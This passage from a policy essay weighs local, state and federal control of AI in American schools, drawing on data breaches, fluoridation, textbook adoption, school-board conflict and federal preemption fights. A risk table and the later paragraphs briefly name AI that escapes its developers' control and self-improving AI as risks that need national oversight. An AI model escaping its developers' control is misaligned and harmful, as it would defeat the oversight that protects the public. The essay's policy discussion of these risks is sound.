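Oates's condition that effects stay local fails whenever many districts depend on one company. In December 2024 a college student in Massachusetts used stolen login details to copy records from PowerSchool, whose software thousands of districts use to keep track of students. Prosecutors said the theft exposed the data of more than 60 million students. Each district had chosen PowerSchool for itself, but making the decisions separately did not limit the harm, because one break-in reached all of the districts.

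Separate decisions also waste effort. If each of the country's roughly 13,300 districts spent 100 hours checking the same AI product, that would take 1.33 million hours, or about 640 years of one person's full-time work, most of it duplicated. In practice, small districts would skip the check. K-12 Dive reports that Delaware's education department has built an "AI assurance lab" that tests products for all the state's districts. Individual districts also have little bargaining power, since even New York and Los Angeles together account for only a small share of Google's school users.

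Local consent in practice means the consent of the local majority. In *Milliken v. Bradley* (1974), the Supreme Court relied on the tradition of local control when it refused to make Detroit's white suburbs join a plan to desegregate the city's mostly Black schools. A school board that bans AI with strong local support can likewise do the most harm to a few children who have little influence over the board, such as those who need reading software. Federal disability law protects some of these children by limiting what the board may decide.

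### A worked example

Suppose 100 similar districts are considering the same AI tool. There is a 60 percent chance that it is good and gives each district 1 unit of benefit a year, and a 40 percent chance that it is bad and does each district h units of harm. One year of use shows whether the tool is good, and districts keep it for a second year only if it is.

If all 100 districts adopt at once, the expected total over two years is:

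100(0.6 − 0.4h) + 60

The 60 is the second year, a 60 percent chance of 1 unit in each of 100 districts. If ten districts go first and the other 90 wait for their results, the expected total is:

10(0.6 − 0.4h) + 60

The second year is the same under both plans, so they differ only in how many districts take the risk of adopting in the first year. Adopting that early has a negative expected value when h is above 1.5, so staggering is better. If the tool's worst outcome is milder than that, the benefit lost by waiting is greater than the harm avoided. At h = 0.5, adopting at once is worth 100 units and staggering 64.

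Staggering loses its advantage if districts skip any of the steps. The table shows the expected totals when a bad tool does twice as much harm as a good tool does good (h = 2).

| What the districts do | Expected total over two years |
|---|---|
| Ten adopt first and share their results | 58 |
| All 100 adopt at once and drop a bad tool after a year | 40 |
| Ten adopt first but don't share their results, and the rest never adopt | 4 |
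| Every district waits for another to go first | 0 |
| Ten adopt first but don't share their results, and the rest adopt anyway in the second year | −14 |
| Ten adopt first, the rest follow in the second year, and nobody measures anything | −22 |

Each district has a reason to let another go first. At h = 2, a district that goes first expects to gain 0.4 units over two years, while one that waits for another's results expects to gain 0.6. At h = 4, a district that goes first expects to lose 0.4 units, so no district would volunteer, even though a single volunteer would give the group an expected total gain of 59. Economists call this free riding, and the usual remedy is for a higher level of government to pay the volunteers.

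Virginia has moved in that direction with a pilot program to fund and evaluate AI in schools and expand what works. A Utah bill came closer to the example. According to FutureEd, it would set up five years of voluntary trials of educational technology, and the state could expand a product to all schools only after an independent evaluation and a vote of the legislature. In the example, each early district expects to lose only 0.2 units in the first year at h = 2, so the state could compensate all ten for 2 units and still have a large net gain.

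The example optimistically assumes that one year is long enough to learn a product's true effect. The two-year Tennessee trial did not isolate the AI tutor's effect, and damage to students' writing or reasoning could take longer to appear. If the first year did not reveal the harm, staggering adoption by a year would only postpone it, and the total would be the same −22 as when nobody measures. The other 90 districts may also buy a newer version in the second year than the one the ten tested.

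Local control doesn't guarantee staggering either, since a vendor can switch on a feature everywhere at once, as Google did with Gemini.

Oates's and Brandeis's arguments are also in tension. The more districts differ, the stronger the case for letting each choose, but the less one district can learn from another's results. The ten early districts can guide the other 90 only because the example treats them all as alike. Real districts are only partly alike. A privacy fault in a product will probably affect all of them, while its effect on learning may depend on how each district's teachers use it.

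### Water fluoridation

Since the 1940s, American towns have each decided whether to add fluoride to their drinking water to prevent tooth decay. The practice began as the kind of experiment Brandeis had in mind. Newburgh, New York, started adding fluoride in 1945, and nearby Kingston went without so that researchers could compare the two cities' children. After ten years, Newburgh's children had about half as much decay as Kingston's.

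Kingston itself has never fluoridated its water. Kingston Creative's *Kingston, NY Helped Prove Fluoride Works. So Why Don't We Use It?*, a local page that favors fluoridation, reports that only 3 percent of people in the surrounding county have fluoridated water, compared with more than 72 percent of Americans on public water systems. It adds that children in Westchester County, where 88 percent of residents have fluoridated water, get a third as many cavities. But Westchester is also much richer, so fluoride probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

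In *The Politics of Community Conflict* (1969), Robert Crain, Elihu Katz and Donald Rosenthal studied how more than 700 cities had handled fluoridation. Their main finding, as Martin summarizes it in *The sociology of the fluoridation controversy* (1989), was that the outcome depended on the form of government. Cities with party politics, where residents had little direct say, were the most likely to adopt fluoridation. Cities with nonpartisan governments gave residents more ways to take part and were more likely to hold a referendum, which fluoridation usually lost. The best-educated communities had the most trouble with fluoridation. Crain and his colleagues concluded that broad participation "spells defeat to fluoridation."

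Polls taken before a fluoridation campaign often showed large majorities in favor. The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky thought that voters then heard people who sounded like experts on both sides, could not tell which had more authority, and chose what seemed the safe option, leaving the water alone. Voters often made the final decision, but scientists expressed the evidence in relative terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fluoridation*. Delay was common even without a vote. New York City's government was stuck on the question from 1953 to 1965, caught between medical consensus and passionate opposition, according to the Gotham Center's *Fluoride in the Water and the Paranoid Style*.

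Martin objected that this research assumed fluoridation was right, which made every rejection look like a failure of democracy. He pointed to scientists with doubts, such as Philip Sutton, who in 1960 found serious flaws in the methods of the classic North American trials. Later evidence gives Martin some support. A 2024 review by Cochrane, which assesses medical research, found that in studies since 1975 fluoridation had prevented decay in only about one baby tooth for every four children, perhaps because most children now use fluoride toothpaste. The same year, the US National Toxicology Program concluded with moderate confidence that children exposed to more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per liter had lower IQs on average. That is about twice the level American water systems aim for, and the program could not determine whether that lower level has any effect.

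Cities that refused fluoridation in the 1950s missed the decades when fluoride seems to have done the most good, and they had not foreseen the findings of 2024 when they refused. Referendums slowed adoption but did little to distinguish harmful measures from helpful ones. The November 2026 votes on data centers followed the same pattern, with residents nearly always choosing the more restrictive side. Voting this way protects people when a danger is real, but it doesn't help them judge whether a danger is real.

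In 2025 the legislatures of Utah and Florida banned water fluoridation statewide, so towns there can no longer choose it, even those that had used it for decades.

### State textbook lists

About twenty states approve textbooks centrally, usually by giving districts a list to choose from, and the rest leave the choice to districts. If state reviewers were much better judges than local committees, the states with central approval should have better textbooks.

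The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped choose California's math textbooks in the 1960s, wrote in his memoir that one publisher missed the deadline and submitted a cover with blank pages inside. Some of the other reviewers rated the blank book slightly higher than the two finished books in the same series. One case proves little about state reviews in general, but newer research has not found large benefits from choosing carefully at any level. A 2020 study by David Blazar and colleagues compared elementary math textbooks in six states and found little difference in how much students learned from them.

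An earlier study did find a difference between textbooks in California. Cory Koedel, Morgan Polikoff and colleagues reported in 2017 that one elementary math textbook raised scores by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations more than its rivals, about as much as the Tennessee AI tutoring package. They could match books to scores only because California makes every school publish which textbooks it uses. Few states have such a rule, so hardly anyone has recorded which textbooks districts elsewhere used, even though those districts have been choosing different ones for decades.

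Oklahoma's new AI law could avoid that mistake. K-12 Dive reports that it requires districts to tell families every year which AI tools are in use and what student data the tools collect. Parents need these lists most, but if the state also compiled them, researchers could compare districts that use a product with districts that don't, and others could learn from the differences.

State lists also concentrate influence, which is how the Gablers in Texas reached classrooms in other states.

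### What conflict costs a district

Fights over local decisions cost money. For *The Costs of Conflict*, Rogers, White and colleagues (2024) surveyed superintendents about disputes over race, LGBTQ students and library books in the 2023–24 school year. Two-thirds reported moderate or high levels of conflict that went beyond ordinary disagreement and involved misinformation, violent language or threats. The superintendent of a mid-sized Western district said it had spent $100,000 on extra security and more than $500,000 on lawyers. He said about 20 of his staff spent 20 hours a week on media inquiries, records requests and false claims, and he valued that time at more than $1 million.

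The researchers put the national cost at about $3.2 billion, according to UCLA, or about $65 per public school student. That is more than four times the roughly $15 per student that Khan Academy's AI tutor costs, but only about a third of 1 percent of national spending on public schools.

The cost estimate is probably too high. Only 467 of roughly 12,500 superintendents answered, fewer than 4 percent, and those who had been through a year of conflict had more reason to respond. Their districts looked much like the rest of the country's, but they may still have seen more conflict. Much of the estimated cost is staff time. The researchers are right to count it, because staff could have spent that time on something else, but districts would have paid the salaries anyway. The people judging what was misinformation were also often its targets.

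*Adult Culture Wars and Student Academic Achievement* (Kogan, 2022) examines whether local disputes harm student learning. Vladimir Kogan, who also worked on the earlier study comparing school board voters with students, combined test scores with a catalog of disputes kept by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He used difference-in-differences, comparing how scores changed in districts after a dispute with how they changed over the same period in districts without one. After a dispute, students lost the equivalent of about 10 days of math learning, and the loss lasted at least four years. It was largest after disputes over race and evolution.

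A district could lose a noticeable part of an AI tutor's benefit by fighting over it. If a middle school student normally gains about 0.3 SD in math over a 180-day year, losing ten days of learning would reduce that gain by about 0.017 SD. This is a small loss, but it is roughly a quarter of the yearly gain from AI tutoring in Tennessee.

The result depends on how comparable the districts were. Kogan (2025) notes that Cato's list covers only disputes that attracted the press, so it misses smaller ones in places with little news coverage. He relies on the timing of each dispute to deal with this, but a district with a failing superintendent may get both a public fight and falling scores. The disputes were about subjects such as mascots, dress codes and evolution, not chatbots, and activists on both the left and the right started them, according to Education Next's *How Adult Culture Wars Affect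 Student Learning*. A loss in math doesn't show that a dispute was a mistake, since Dover's parents had good reason to sue.

Moving decisions to the state might not save this money. Rogers and colleagues count more than 300 state bills on race, books and LGBTQ students between 2021 and 2024, and the bills themselves became subjects of local conflict.

### Kogan's argument against elected boards

Kogan argues more broadly, in *Locally Elected School Boards Are Failing* (Education Next, 2022), that elected school boards mostly respond to adults. Voters in South Carolina appeared to reward board members for better test scores in 2000, when the scores first became public, but not in the next two elections. In Ohio, Kogan and his co-authors found little sign that widely publicized school ratings affected election results. Californians held board members responsible for learning only when the election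 coincided with a presidential race. Where scores mattered, they usually changed a candidate's vote share by less than 5 percentage points. In a survey designed to get honest answers, 40 percent of California board members said they felt no pressure from voters to close racial achievement gaps.

When schools reopened in the fall of 2020, local partisanship predicted whether a district returned to in-person classes better than its COVID case numbers did. Under Oates's theorem, one would expect local decisions to follow local conditions. The variation among districts did have one benefit, because it let researchers compare them and find that test scores had fallen further where schools stayed remote for longer, but that evidence came after the decisions had been made.

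This matters for AI because the worked example depends on boards dropping a tool that doesn't work. If voters rarely punish poor learning, a board that keeps a useless or mildly harmful tutor faces little electoral risk. But a leaked recording or a chatbot's dangerous advice to a child would draw a crowd to a board meeting, and boards respond to crowds. Elections therefore probably make boards correct scandals faster than gradual harm.

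In Education Next's *When School Board Elections Lose Their Voice*, Anna Egalite of North Carolina State University reviews a 16-state study by Kogan and two colleagues. She agrees that the link between results and board turnover is weak, but adds that mayoral control and state takeovers have not produced stellar results either. In 2022, Beth Schueler and Joshua Bleiberg found that 35 state takeovers brought no academic gain on average. Kogan accepts this, and told Chalkbeat that his book does not propose getting rid of school boards and that he is open to the possibility that they are the best of the bad options. He wants elections held in November of even years, school ratings based on how much students improve, and more school choice for disadvantaged children. The ratings would help most with AI, because a board needs to see that students have stopped improving before it can drop a bad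 tool.

Other scholars think Kogan asks the wrong thing of boards. Bridgeforth, Marsh and colleagues (2025), in *Democracy For What and For Whom?*, cite the reply that "flaws aren't failures" and that boards still give residents a way to take part in public decisions. But the paper also cites studies in which boards used their meeting rules to limit what Black parents could say. The researchers interviewed ten California board members. Seven thought the purpose of democracy was to promote the common good, and half had trouble defining democracy. Ten interviews can't show how well boards work, but they show that these members see their job as more than raising test scores.

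That reply is stronger for AI than for reading and math. Parents' objections to chatbots often concern privacy, trust and what childhood should be like, which no test measures. A board that restricted a useful product in response might score badly by Kogan's standard and still have done what residents wanted. But elected boards can't take much credit for the restrictions of 2026. New York's came from a mayor and Los Angeles's from administrators.

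### Which level can act on which risk

Whether local control makes AI safer depends on the risk. A local body is useful when it can see the harm and has the power to stop it.

| Risk | Who can act on it best | What a local body can do |
|---|---|---|
| Students handing in AI work, or teachers grading with AI | Schools and school boards | Set the rule and train teachers |
| Students' records going to a vendor | School boards, backed by state privacy law | Refuse the contract or limit the data |
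| Features switched on by default, or chatbots that pose as friends | State or national government, through rules on product design | Block the feature, if it can find a way |
| One company's hold over schools' software | National competition authorities | Buy jointly or change vendors |
| Higher electricity bills from data centers | State utility regulators | Refuse the site or set terms for water and noise |
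| AI used for weapons or large cyberattacks, or AI that escapes its developers' control | National governments, and agreements between them | Very little |

Local control is strongest against the first two risks. A principal can find out within a week that ninth graders are submitting essays they can't explain, and no one in Washington is better placed to respond. A school board can also keep companies from getting recordings of six-year-olds by deciding that the district won't collect them.

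A district can block a badly designed feature only for its own students, so one rule about which features companies may turn on for children would do more than thousands of local filters. Local action still helps find faults. Boards and parents, for example, noticed the problem with search summaries before any regulator acted.

Local rules do little to reduce the risks from the most dangerous AI capabilities. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, a school district's ban on student use would hardly affect that risk. The danger depends on what the developer builds and who can get access, and anyone with an internet connection may be able to use a model trained in another state. A county can't do much by refusing a data center either, since the developer can look for another county. A national government can inspect developers and stop a release, but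 it can't bind developers abroad, so part of the problem needs agreement between countries.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress from Massachusetts, proposes ways to act on these risks in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026). She wants independent evaluators working inside the largest AI companies, reports of near misses as well as serious incidents, and government power to pause a model when its developer fails to control a catastrophic risk. A school board doesn't have the staff, legal authority or access to do any of this.

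A local restriction can therefore reassure residents about dangers it does not reduce. Parents who win a moratorium have limited what happens in class, but they and their legislators would be mistaken to count that as progress on the dangers in the table's last row.

### What states require of districts

Most states have so far given school districts advice on AI rather than requirements. According to *The Struggle to Control Academic Content*, from the National Association of State Boards of Education, 37 states have guidance on AI in schools, though it rarely addresses kindergarten. At least six states, including Ohio and Maryland, require every district to have an AI policy.

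A requirement to have an AI policy can mean very little. Ohio's statute does not say what the policy must contain and requires nobody to teach or use AI, according to the law firm KJK's *Ohio's July 1, 2026 School AI Policy Deadline* (2026). A board may adopt the state's model policy word for word. If hundreds of boards do so, they lose the advantages of local choice without gaining the enforcement a state rule would bring. The requirement does at least force each board to hold a vote, which residents can attend.

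Maryland gives districts more help. Its law requires each district to name an AI coordinator, and requires the state to write a rubric for judging AI tools and to train teachers. With 13,300 districts in the country, this division of work makes more sense than Ohio's, because the state does the work every district needs once and leaves the choice of tools to people who know the schools. It is too early to know whether small districts will use the rubric.

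Some state bills would take decisions away from local boards. One in New York would ban most classroom AI below ninth grade. South Carolina's H.B. 5253 would require parents' written consent before a child uses AI and would let parents sue a district that broke the rules. FutureEd listed both as proposals in June. A right to sue would probably change districts' behavior more than any model policy, as the cost of losing a lawsuit did in Dover, but it would also lead cautious superintendents to avoid useful products.

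The mandates mostly concern procedure. In one week of June 2026, four large districts acted on AI, and Whiteboard Advisors, a consulting firm, observed that the argument was over "who decides, and how fast," not over what works. No state law passed so far requires districts to report whether students learned more. Without those results, the ten early districts in the worked example have nothing to share.

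### Federal preemption

Congress has repeatedly tried to override state AI laws but has not yet succeeded. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on them in a large budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters then tried to add a ban to the annual defense bill, but in December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said that bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Later that month President Trump ordered his advisers to draft a national law that would replace state ones, and the White House sent Congress a framework in March 2026. The framework would shield developers from lawsuits and avoid creating a new regulator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026).

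The proposals have since become narrower. In June Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced a reworked part of it as the FRONTIER Act, which covers the most advanced models and would require their largest developers to undergo outside audits. The bill preempts less state law than the draft did, and Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases. In September Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

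These fights are mainly about state laws on AI companies, such as California's and New York's rules for advanced models and Illinois's requirement of annual safety audits. School policies are in less danger. According to DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*, Trump's order asked for a national law that would leave alone state rules on child safety, state purchasing and data center infrastructure (other than general permitting reforms). Courts generally treat a government that declines to buy something as a customer, not a regulator, which would help a school district that refuses a chatbot. A statewide law on how companies may design AI for children is less protected, because its survival would depend on how Congress defined child safety. AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation*, written for campaigners against data centers,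 warns that the administration's plan would override local laws as well as state ones.

Whether local control makes AI deployment safer depends largely on whether national law sets a floor, which states and districts may exceed, or a ceiling, which forbids anything stricter. The 1974 student privacy law is a floor, so California and New York could pass stricter laws after inBloom. A floor on the design of AI for children would protect students in districts that never hold a vote and leave boards free to be more cautious. Vendors would lose some uniformity, which is their main argument for a ceiling. That argument is reasonable for testing advanced models, since fifty different audits of one model would add cost and little safety. It is weak for classroom rules, which only require vendors to provide working controls for turning features on and off.

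The history of tobacco gives a reason to be suspicious of laws that cap how strict local rules can be. Victor Crawford, a former Tobacco Institute lobbyist, said in 1995 that the industry always put preemption first because it could not win at the local level, where its opponents were the council members' neighbors. Many states passed laws in those years that stopped towns from restricting smoking. Local ordinances worked well against smoking because the harm occurred in a room the town could regulate and nobody could change the product with an overnight update. Neither is true of the most advanced AI models, so Crawford's account supports local power over classrooms more than local power over developers.

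Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act to cover newer risks, including AI that improves itself. Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so she and Obernolte would have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will have majorities in both houses of the new Congress.
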